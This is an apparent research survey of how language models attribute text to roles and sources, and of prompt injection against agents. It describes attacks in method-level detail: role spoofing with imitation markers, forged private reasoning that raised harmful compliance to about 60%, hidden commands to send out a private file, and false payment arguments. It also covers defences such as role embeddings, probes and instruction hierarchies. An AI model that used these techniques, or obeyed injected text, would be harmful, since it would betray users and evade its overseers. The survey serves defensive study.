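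To isolate the cause, the researchers compared three small models that differed only in how they handled position and attention. Removing positional encoding from the layers that see the whole text roughly halved the use of position relative to the other methods. That model was much better at returning several requested items at once, but worse at picking one item from similar ones. When four keys shared two of their four words, it found the right one 57% of the time, compared with 85% for the uniform model. An agent working with two sub-agents called "mail-search-1" and "mail-search-2" faces this kind of problem.

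### How many links a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how recall falls as a list grows. Each trial listed K entities, each with a one-word task, and then asked for one entity's task. They defined a model's capacity as the length at which recall falls halfway from its level for a single link to chance. Among 11 models of up to about 3 billion parameters, capacity followed

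K₅₀ = c × N^0.82

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore raised capacity by a factor of about 1.8, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.73).

A coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters found capacities from 3 to 24, the highest value the test could measure. Size alone did not explain the differences. Models in the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6, although the largest had 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. Newer models had a median capacity of 16. In one family with versions from before and after instruction training, capacity was 16 at every stage.

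With eight links, the median recall of eight models fell from 54% with no unrelated text to 20% after 256 tokens of it, not far above the 12.5% expected from naming one of the eight tasks at random. These models are small, so their scores don't establish limits for the large models that run commercial agents. The sensitivity to unrelated text is more worrying, because it appeared in all eight models and wasn't related to their capacity.

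Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that recall errors cluster near the right position, but in Ravulapalli and Chadha's capacity experiments, wrong answers came from neighbouring entries no more often than chance would predict. Recall in those experiments was best at the start of the list and did not recover at the end. The filler before the question might explain the lack of recovery, but the experiments did not isolate its effect.

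### When a link changes

Permissions change during a task, so it matters how models handle updates. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told models what three boxes contained, said that the contents of two had been swapped, and then asked about one box. A model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or keep the old record and apply the swap only when asked.

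The evidence favours the second account. Patching at the end of the swap sentence had a limited effect on the box in question, while patching just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Some of these heads redirect the search from the old box to the one it was swapped with, and the model then reads the object from the sentence that first mentioned it. Oh and Demberg found similar circuits in three other models, though the details differed between model families. Their main tests used a single swap, so models could handle a long series of changes differently.

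Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached the same conclusion using seven boxes and instructions to put, remove or move objects. Just before the model named the contents of one box, probes could detect with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box. Accuracy stayed below 30% for probes of object locations across all seven boxes. The model seems to gather the relevant information once the text specifies a box, rather than tracking the contents of every box throughout.

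When an object is removed from a box, the models attach a tag to it. The tag makes them less likely to name that object, whichever box the question concerns. Tang and colleagues predicted from this that models would fail in certain situations, confirmed the failures in behavioural tests, and partly repaired them by cancelling the tag.

### From "Alex has the map" to "the user ordered the payment"

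Suppose that a model binds every fact in its transcript perfectly. It could still get Ana's payment wrong.

In these experiments, the text states each link outright. In a transcript, many passages share the same role tag. If twenty tool messages precede the payment, linking the new account number to "tool" doesn't show whether it came from the landlord's notice or a newsletter. The model would have to rely on names inside the messages, and whoever writes a message chooses the names in it.

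A model can also bind a claim to the right entity when the claim is false. If the notice contains the sentence "Ana has approved the new account", a model with flawless binding will link Ana to the approval, whether or not she gave it. In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, the correct record is "notice says (Ana says …)", and the model has to keep the "notice says" part. The stories about Bob and Carla don't test this, because their narrator is always reliable.

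The models that Tang and colleagues studied assembled the state of a box only when the text required it. An assistant filling in `send_money(recipient, amount)` needs an account number, but the assistant doesn't have to identify who supplied it. It might therefore never look up the source, even if its activations contain everything needed. A harness could require the model to name a source for every argument, which would at least prompt the lookup.

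Finally, a model may know who wrote an instruction and obey it anyway. Ravulapalli and Chadha separate the two problems with a simple identity. Let r be the probability that the model retrieves every link it needs, e₁ the probability that it breaks the policy when it has retrieved them, and e₀ the probability that it does so when it hasn't. Then:

Pr(violation) = r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₀

If an assistant pays the new account in 30% of cases even when it correctly recalls that the number came from the notice, then e₁ is 0.3. The violation rate would be 30% even with perfect recall. The binding experiments provide evidence about r but not about e₁.

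Training may also make models less likely to treat roles as abstract markers. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on patterns such as ABA and ABB. When any word could fill either role in training, swapping the model's internal marker for the role changed its answer in 98% of cases. When each word always filled the same role, the swap almost never changed the answer, yet the models still did almost perfectly on ordinary tests. When the researchers reversed the roles, these models failed if their vocabulary was small, but not if it was larger. If commands in a chat model's training data nearly always come from users, the model could learn that a command means a user is speaking. That would fit the role confusion Ye and colleagues found, but Li and Webb did not test chat roles.

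### Predictions for parties and permissions

With many parties, the main risk is that an action depends on several links at once. Ana's payment might depend on who set the amount, who supplied the account, which limit applies and whether she has since changed it. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the chance of retrieving every link is at least 1 minus the sum of the individual error rates, and at most the recall rate of the link recalled least reliably. If an assistant recalls each of four links 95% of the time, it gets all four right between 80% and 95% of the time. The figure is closer to 95% if the errors tend to coincide.

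An instruction in the middle of a transcript should be harder to trace than one at either end. Ana's request usually comes near the start, and the notice may be among the last things the assistant reads before it pays. A restriction she adds halfway through, such as "ask me before paying anyone new", has the weakest positional signal. Distinctive wording should help the lexical method find it. These are predictions about retrieval, and a model might still give a restriction extra weight because of its content.

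Revoked permissions look even riskier. Suppose Ana lets her assistant pay a letting agency and later withdraws the permission. If models process permissions the way they process swapped boxes, the original grant stays in place, and the withdrawal takes effect only if the model applies it at the moment of payment. The removal tag suggests that models could also refuse requests that are still authorized. If Ana withdraws the agency's right to approve repairs but not the landlord's, a model that suppresses "approve repairs" everywhere would wrongly refuse the landlord too. A harness avoids both errors if it keeps current permissions in its own table and checks the table before each call.

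### SpeakerBind, the nearest direct test

Some experiments examine how models link statements to the people who made them. *Who Says What* (2026) describes a mechanism that binds speakers to their words in models that process sound and video, first with four speakers and then five and six.

*Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) introduces a larger behavioural test, the SpeakerBind benchmark, which simulates an assistant shared by several people. Two to ten users talk to the assistant in separate sessions, which the benchmark then interleaves into one history averaging 138 to 187 turns, depending on the task. Users discuss the same topics but report different facts, so to answer "What hobbies did I practice?" a model has to find the asker's own sessions rather than just search for hobbies.

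Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 71.9% accuracy across the benchmark's three kinds of task when each turn carried a correct written speaker label, and 24.2% without labels. With labels, it scored about 80% on following one user's changing plans and on connecting a goal to a later action, but only 57% on collecting every matching fact about a user while leaving out facts about anyone else.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the written labels with markers computed from each speaker's voice, which worked almost as well at 70.4%. When they assigned the relevant turns to the wrong speakers, the model's average accuracy against the original answers fell to 3%. The model depended on the markers whether or not they were right. In an agent, good binding therefore can't make up for a harness that labels a stranger's text as the user's.

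SpeakerBind tests facts, and all its users have equal authority. None of the other experiments described here tests whether a model links an instruction to the party that issued it, although such a test may exist elsewhere. Ravulapalli and Chadha outlined one but did not run it. Each resource would have an authorized action and a source of authority, and the model would get help with retrieval in some randomly chosen trials. The researchers would score the model's recall separately from its actions, and would include permitted requests to detect models that refuse everything.

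## Experiments on how models represent the author of a passage

A role tag distinguishes Ana from both her landlord and an impostor, though not the landlord from the impostor. A model that tracked tags reliably could therefore at least rule out Ana as the source of the notice. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a two-layer network could do this tracking simply by finding the last genuine message marker and reading the role name after it. Much larger models, however, often rely on other cues.

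### How a role probe works

A researcher can train a probe on a model's activations to find out what role the model assigns to a passage. In real conversations, the obvious training data, the role tag always matches the writing style. Text with a user tag, for example, also reads like questions and requests. A probe trained on this data could score perfectly by learning only the style, and the researcher would learn nothing about the tag.

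Ye and colleagues removed this confound by placing the same text inside every role tag. They used 250 passages of ordinary web text, which belong to no role, and this gave about 1,250 sequences per model. The probe had to predict the tag from the activations for the words inside it, without seeing the activations for the tag itself. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probe could succeed only by detecting the tag's effect on the activations for the text that followed. The researchers also padded the sequences with random text so that the probe could not use a word's position to predict the tag.

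The probe gives each token a probability for each role. A token's user score is the probability that it is user text, and its reasoning score is the probability that it is the model's private reasoning. Before using a probe, the researchers checked that it could identify roles in real conversations, which its training data did not include.

### Style against the tag

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average reasoning score of 85%. The score was still 83% after the researchers deleted every tag, even though the probe had learned to detect only the effect of tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

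They then placed 200 conversations inside tool tags to imitate a prompt injection. If the tag alone determined the user score, the score would fall to about zero.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

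Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style activate the same internal feature, and that style activates it more strongly. They also write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. The scores support the first conclusion better than the second, because a probe measures only certain directions in the activations, and information about the tag could remain in others.

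In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell instructions from data in models that used ordinary markers to separate the two. They chose prompts that ruled out simple clues such as telltale words. The probes could not reliably tell instructions from data in the first layers, but they could several layers later. Information about a passage's source may therefore reach the later layers but still influence how the model treats the passage less than style does.

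### Misread text and obeyed text

Ye and colleagues tested whether wrong role scores are connected with behaviour by having gpt-oss-20b summarize web pages that hid a command to send out a private file. The command was identical in all 1,000 attempts, but the text around it came in 212 variants, some of which attributed it to a user or a tool. The researchers measured the user score of the command alone, before the model wrote anything. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest band of scores and 70% in the highest.

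False claims about the command's source had a large effect on the user score. Variants that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Such claims might also persuade a model in some other way, so the researchers ran a regression that included both the claimed role and the user score. Among variants that claimed the same role, each additional 10 percentage points of user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

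Another attack imitated the model's private reasoning. The forged text said that a forbidden request was acceptable, and a model that mistook this for its own conclusion had no reason to examine it again. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests in a standard test, but with about 60% on average when forged reasoning was added. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time, nearly as often as plausible ones (63%).

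The forgery's success depended heavily on its style. When another model reworded the forged reasoning in ordinary language but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the rewording lowered the forged text's reasoning score from 79% to 29%. The model's own reasoning scored 68%, less than the original forgery.

Those models date from 2025. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that leading commercial models now mostly resist forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't match their own style. If so, the models still rely on style, and an attacker with a better imitation might succeed again.

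### Does the misreading cause the obedience?

These results have two possible explanations. A user-like style could make the model represent a passage as the user's, and that representation could make the model obey it. Or the style could produce the representation and the obedience separately, in which case the score would predict obedience, but changing the representation would not change whether the model obeys.

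The thermometer comparison comes from Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses). Mogford replicated the main results on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card, then tried to separate the two explanations using 16 harmful questions. Each question had two versions of the forged reasoning, one in its original style and one reworded.

The first method was steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and leaves the text unchanged. Mogford used it to raise and lower the reasoning score, and the success rate barely moved. To check whether steering could change the success rate at all, Mogford ran a positive control using the difference in activations between attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused. Steering refused prompts towards compliance changed success from 25% to 19%, and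 steering successful ones towards refusal changed it from 75% to 62%. With 16 questions, these are changes of one and two questions. Because the control did not show that steering could change the outcome, the earlier null result is not evidence that the reasoning score tracks success without causing it.

Activation patching had a stronger effect. Copying the activations of the reworded text over those of the original cut success from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size cut it just as much, so the drop could have come from damage to the activations. An enlarged swap of only the role directions also had no more effect than a random one.

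Mogford slightly favored the thermometer explanation for two other reasons. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded activations lay outside the probe's role directions, and the reasoning score stopped predicting success among texts of the same style. Both reasons are weak, because the remaining 5% could account for the whole effect, and texts in one style may not vary enough in their scores for a relationship to show.

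In a comment on Mogford's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe's directions only measure the role feature and do not cause the behaviour, and added that the team's own early steering results had not been robust. The causal claim relies instead on instrumental variables, a method from economics. When researchers can't control a suspected cause directly, they vary something else that affects the outcome only through that cause.

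The web page experiment uses the text around the command as its instrument. Changing that text while keeping the command the same moves the user score and the success rate together. Success can't have influenced the score, because the researchers measured the score first. To explain this result, a hidden third factor would have to respond to both real role tags and false claims about the role, and also drive obedience. The author argues that any such factor would be the perceived role, or a part of it.

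The argument's weak point is its assumption that the surrounding text affects obedience only through the perceived role. Some variants might also make the command easier to notice on a long page, or make it look like the start of a new message. The regression reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since variants that claim the same role also differ in layout. The author concedes that the argument is weaker for forged reasoning, because rewording changes many things at once.

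In July 2026, another experiment successfully steered gpt-oss-20b. It presented the same hidden command after a claim that a user had written it and after a claim that it was tool output, then used the difference in activations as the steering direction. Keeping the command the same gave a cleaner direction than comparing two writing styles. Adding this direction to commands labeled as tool output raised their success rate from near 0 to about 80%, while a random direction had no comparable effect. Subtracting it from commands attributed to a user lowered their success rate to almost zero. Each success rate comes from 50 runs, or 20 for the random direction, which is plenty for an effect this large.

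Evidence from other models is mixed. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) built a direction for each of five open models from pairs of episodes that differed in whether the model followed a hidden instruction. In four of them, adding the direction made the model obey more often and subtracting it made the model obey less often. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adding it raised the hidden instructions' success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. The fifth model already obeyed every time, so he could test only whether subtracting the direction reduced obedience. But these directions capture obedience, which may differ from perceived role. Russinovich reports that the role signal was causally tied to obedience in one model but not in another. He also found two directions that cleanly separated attacks from ordinary text but had no causal effect, as Mogford had warned could happen.

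There is now good evidence that gpt-oss-20b's internal representation of text as coming from the user affects whether it obeys that text. Changing only the activations, and not the words, made the model obey instructions it had refused and refuse instructions it had obeyed. The direction used to change the activations may represent more than the user role, since a sign that a user is speaking also suggests that a new message has begun. It is uncertain whether the finding holds for most other models.

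The evidence is weaker for forged reasoning. Rewording experiments show that forgeries succeed because of their style, but no one in this dispute has changed the outcome by changing only the model's internal representation of reasoning. It remains plausible that models mistake the forgery for their own thoughts, mainly because they accepted absurd arguments in it.

### Other cues that an attacker can forge

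Style is one of several cues to who wrote a passage. Edelman and colleagues distinguish a passage's content (its style and sense) from its structure (whatever seems to mark the start of a message). Typed text can resemble such a marker, though it can't produce a genuine one.

The researchers tested content and structure separately by showing models a conversation and asking whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. To test content, they merged several real messages into one, so that some passages sounded wrong for their tag. To test structure, they filled the messages with random web text and added imitation markers. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content. The finding that style dominates therefore describes some models better than others.

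Attacks that combined both cues worked on every model. In one test, the hidden tasks came from the same harmless pool as the user's own, so their source was the only reason for a model to refuse them. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time.

The researchers also used office tasks from AgentDojo, some of which a model might refuse no matter who asked. Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's tasks 28.6% of the time when the real user requested them and 29.7% of the time when a tool result imitated the user. The source made little difference, so the attack's low success rate is not evidence that the model resists injection. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, following the imitation about 63% as often as the real user. All these tests let the attacker put any text into a tool result, so attacks should succeed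 less often in a harness that filters out imitation markers.

Position may be the strongest cue for system text. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from conversations with gpt-oss-20b and found that the opening words scored close to 100% as system text. The score fell steadily after that. A correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens into the transcript scored only about 5%. If other models behave this way, they may not attribute a rule to the developer when it appears late in a long system message. However, the researchers tested only one model, and system training varies a lot between models.

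### What models learn from training on roles

Developers train their models to respect roles, but a model can do well in that training without learning what a role is. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a version of GPT-3.5 trained to rank instructions by source. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence that lifted the restriction. The model should comply if that sentence is in the system message, because it comes from the party that set the restriction, but should still refuse if it is in the user's message, where it has no authority.

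| | Refusals when the user lifts the restriction | Refusals when the system message lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Before role training | 100% | 74% |
| After role training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Training had made the model *less* sensitive to who was speaking. It had apparently learned to refuse whenever a sentence of this kind appeared. The trained model would score almost perfectly on a benchmark that puts such sentences only in user messages.

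To study the problem without familiar attacks, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the system message set a task, and the user's message could be read as material for the task or as a separate instruction. For instance, the system message might ask the model to classify a question, and the user's message would be a question that the model was supposed to classify rather than answer.

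The trained model resisted many attacks, but its output stayed largely the same when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. It had learned which types of task to carry out, regardless of who requested them. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 96%.

The model had also learned a second shortcut. It gave special weight to whatever stood nearest the start and treated the rest of the system message like the user's text. In a simple password-checking task, the model resisted every attack as long as the key instruction came first. When a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" preceded it, accuracy fell below 50%. The researchers got a similar decline by changing only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. This fits the position effect that Ye and colleagues later found inside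 gpt-oss-20b.

Edelman and colleagues found that further training replaced one shortcut in their two-layer toy model with another. After ordinary training, the model inferred the role from nearby words. After they trained it to resist text that imitated the user's style, it used role names at the start of messages instead. But it did not distinguish genuine role names from imitations, so structural attacks that had previously failed now succeeded.

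A real model, Qwen3.5-27B, showed a similar gap. Training it against imitation markers did not protect it against misleading content. Training it against misleading content instead raised accuracy to at most 36.2% on a few kinds of imitation marker and did not help with imitations of Qwen's own format. In both cases, the model resisted new attacks of the type it was trained against, so a developer who tested only that type would see excellent results.

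### Building the role into the model

If a marker at the start of a message is too weak a signal, a designer can attach the role to every token. Wang and colleagues did this by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 between the position numbers of the system message and those of the user's message. In the Llama model not trained on swapped examples, this raised resistance to system message extraction from 33% to 62%. Resistance to task takeover rose only from 33% to 37% on one test and fell from 90% to 85% on another.

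Other designs change the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. Normally "900" has the same embedding in Ana's request as in the notice, so the model must use context to tell the two apart. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed segment embeddings, which add one learned list of numbers to the embedding of every instruction token and another to the embedding of every data token.

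ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, replacing each pair of numbers (a, b) with (−b, a). The rotation adds no learned parameters and preserves the relations among data tokens, but it makes their source visible to the model from the first layer. The harness decides which tokens to rotate, so the text of the notice cannot change the notice's label.

The researchers compared the designs on six models without training any of them on attacks. They mainly measured whether a model follows an extra instruction when it appears among the instructions but not when it appears in the data. ASIDE scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than ordinary markers on this measure, while segment embeddings gave no consistent improvement. On one set of injections hidden in text, ASIDE reduced average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set, it reduced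 attack success only from 45% to 36%, and success rose for one model.

Probe results may explain why rotation did better. Both designs made instructions and data perfectly separable at the first layer, but with segment embeddings the separation declined in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model. In a causal test, Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings of instructions and left everything else unchanged, and the model followed the injected text almost twice as often.

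Another way to stop the signal from fading is to repeat it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a learned role vector to each token's activations at every layer:

new activations = old activations + s(layer, role)

This adds about 400,000 parameters to a model with 8 billion. The researchers trained all their models on examples of injection, after which simple attacks almost never worked against any design. To find a difference between the designs, they needed an attacker who could use the model's weights to search for effective text. The figures below show how often that attack succeeded in making the model print a fixed word.

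| Where the role signal enters | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers between passages | 38% | 88% | 77% |
| Every token's embedding | 48% | 37% | 20% |
| Every layer | 4% | 23% | 11% |

A different training method, which shows the model a good and a bad response to each attack, reduced the figures for the every-layer design to between 2% and 5%. Segment embeddings helped two of the three models here, although Zverev and colleagues had found little benefit from them. The training may explain the difference, since training on injections gives a model more incentive to use the signal.

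Both ASIDE and the every-layer design have been tested only on single exchanges, while an agent's transcript may contain dozens of tool results. Kariyappa and Suh give system and user instructions the same rank, so their signal can't distinguish a developer's text from a user's. According to Edelman and colleagues, the studies of segment embeddings and position gaps did not test imitation markers, the cue that worked well on commercial models.

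The newer *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) sorts tokens into four rings: system, assistant, user and untrusted. It adds an origin embedding to each token and lowers the attention from user and assistant tokens to untrusted ones. This directly reduces the flow of information from untrusted text, but Ana's assistant has to read her mail, so the mail can still influence it.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can't prevent prompt injection perfectly if it represents trusted and untrusted text in the same way and lacks an enforced separation between control and data. Role embeddings partly address the first condition, but they don't enforce a separation. Untrusted text still enters the same attention operations as the user's request, and only training determines what the model does with the role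 label.

### Detecting a misread role, and a limit of role signals

If the harness could detect which role the model had assigned to a passage, it could raise an alarm whenever that role differed from the tag. Ye and colleagues suggested this use for their probes, and Edelman and colleagues developed it.

The researchers first asked the model who had written each part of a tool result. Its answers were accurate unless the injected text told it what to say. When it did, Gemma 4 31B's answers revealed almost none of the attacks. Probes worked better. The researchers trained them on conversations made entirely of random tokens, so the probes had no style to learn, and then flagged tool results that the model represented as user text. This method separated clean text from injected text almost perfectly on attacks the probes had not seen. With at most 1% false alarms, it also beat probes trained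 on realistic injections.

This kind of detector catches only text that the model mistakes for a user's, so it would miss a notice that merely states a false account number.

Russinovich separately tested attacks of this type, in which the agent makes a legitimate call but an attacker supplies one of the arguments. For ordinary injections, his probes could detect the decision to obey in the activations for the retrieved text. For a false argument, they could detect it only once the model began to write the argument. His defence steers every tool result away from the direction for obedience. Across the five models, it reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from between 10% and 49% to at most 8%. But when an attacker could try 24 wordings of a false argument, at least one worked in 13 of 18 cases. In the benchmark's banking tasks, the successful text was a false line in a bill. Russinovich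 concludes that agents also need controls on where each argument came from.

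## Behavioural tests of obedience and source memory

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Outsiders can still give a model conflicting instructions and see which it follows, or ask it who said what.

If Ana's assistant sends her rent to the account in the notice, it may have mistaken the notice for Ana's own words, which is a failure of attribution. Or it may have known the source and given it too much weight, in which case clearer role tags wouldn't help. The payment is the same either way, so a test that scores only actions can't separate the two problems unless it removes one of them, for example by writing each party's authority next to its instruction.

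### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output, and trained a model to follow it. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user. The rule, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define it in *IH-Challenge*, works down through the ranks. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the higher-ranked messages still allow, and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the message at rank i. Then:

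Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only when it is compatible with everything above it. This resolves conflicts but doesn't establish whether an instruction was authorized. Ana asked her assistant to pay her rent and named no account, so an email that said "pay the new account" would not conflict with anything she wrote, and the formula would let it determine the recipient. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter because it gives tool output no authority by default.

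In two benchmarks from 2025, models often failed to prioritise instructions from the higher-ranked source. *IHEval* tested 13 models on system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool output. *Control Illusion*, by Geng and colleagues, tested six models on conflicts between system and user messages. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), Geng and colleagues found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" inside a user message influenced models more than the system role did.

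Training has improved since then. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks in which a higher-ranked message set a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN. Another model wrote the lower-ranked message, testing drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising those that failed to make it break the rule. A short program checked whether each reply followed the rule. The average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score on OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public test that includes injections it rose only from 88% to 91%.

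The researchers also hired 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts, usually offering a $510 bounty for each combination of system and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the model before training and 11.7% after, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. A second check on the model's output lowered the figure to 7.1%. A company that processes thousands of payments would still want a far lower rate.

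Some training tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message described as not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A benchmark that measured only obedience to the higher rank would therefore have scored the worse model higher.

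### Current models on conflicts and long rankings

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, a tool returned text containing an instruction the user hadn't given. The figures below show how often the model followed the higher-ranked party's requirements.

| Model | User against system message | Tool output against user |
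|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models of early 2026 almost always passed, and developers have released stronger ones since. But some models that handled conflicts with users well did worse on conflicts with tools. Grok was one of them, scoring 31.0% on tool conflicts. Its score rose to 88.9% when the system message included a detailed warning about prompt injection. Grok could evidently recognize the injected instructions, at least by their appearance, but often didn't disregard them unless told to.

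A perfect score here also covers only the benchmark's attacks, which follow four fixed patterns. Edelman and colleagues' attacks, which imitated the user more thoroughly, still misled the later Claude Opus 4.8. McCauley and colleagues work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

An office assistant may need more than three or four ranks of instruction, because it could take instructions from a department head, a team leader, a configuration file and several sub-agents. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 ranks. They tagged every instruction with its rank, so the model did not need to attribute it to a source, and told the model to follow the instruction with the lower number when two conflicted. A coding task might include one instruction to indent with tabs and another,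 with a different rank, to indent with two spaces.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 13 models and passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. A single mistake fails the whole task, so these low pass rates don't mean that the models usually obeyed the wrong instruction. In the coding tasks, a model should follow about six of the twelve style instructions. If it followed each of those six 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass only 53% of the tasks.

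Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points between coding tasks with 6 ranks and no conflicts and tasks with 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts, even though the number of instructions to satisfy stayed the same. The design doesn't separate the effect of the ranks from that of the conflicts. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues also used a version in which the higher number takes priority, and shifted the numbers by up to 3 without changing their order. The shift reversed the outcome of at least 8% of coding tasks for five of six models, though randomness may explain some of these reversals.

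### Position can look like obedience

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a harness ranks each source by where it places that source's text. A system message therefore differs from a user message in position and wording as well as role tag. Laddha and colleagues separated these factors by moving the same line of text around. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, five sources each demand a different way of capitalizing field names, so the reply shows which source the model followed.

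The tests covered 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with up to 122 billion parameters. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When each line had its own message, they followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the policy less often than not. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. These percentages exclude replies that followed none of the conflicting lines.

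When the task was to call a tool or write a file, moving the policy out of the real system message and into a user message, with its label unchanged, made it more effective by 6 to 49 percentage points across all the models. The system message also held the tool descriptions, and their placement may explain part of the gap. Even so, a benchmark that always puts the highest-ranked instruction first can't show whether a model follows rank or favours early text. It also can't show whether a model that fails has misjudged the role or follows whatever comes last.

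### Several users with different authority

The instruction hierarchy treats "the user" as one party, but a workplace assistant may serve many. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several principals. Chat formats have no separate role tag for each person, so they wrote each speaker's name and authority into a single user message. The models therefore only had to keep track of who was speaking, not work it out.

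In the test of conflicting users, a chief executive might order a halt to new model development while an engineer asks for help continuing it. The model lists the requests it accepts. If A is the set it accepts and V the set it should accept, its score is:

F₁ = 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|)

The score falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9, and GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1. A model that chose correctly could still make mistakes in carrying out the request. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed, but 86.8% of the time when users disagreed.

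To test whether the other users caused the errors, the researchers gave four older models each top-ranked user's request on its own. Accuracy rose by 6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Qwen3-30B, the two weaker models. It hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the other users weren't the main source of error for the stronger models. In another control, the prompt gave the highest authority to someone with a junior title and stated that titles didn't matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it gave some weight to seniority despite the stated rule. The other three models followed the rule as well as before.

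In a second scenario, the assistant controlled access to confidential data, such as salaries. Some users had permission to see the data, while others tried to get it through pressure, role-play or false claims of authorization. The privacy score measures how well a model withheld data from unauthorized users, and the utility score measures how well it served authorized ones.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
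|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

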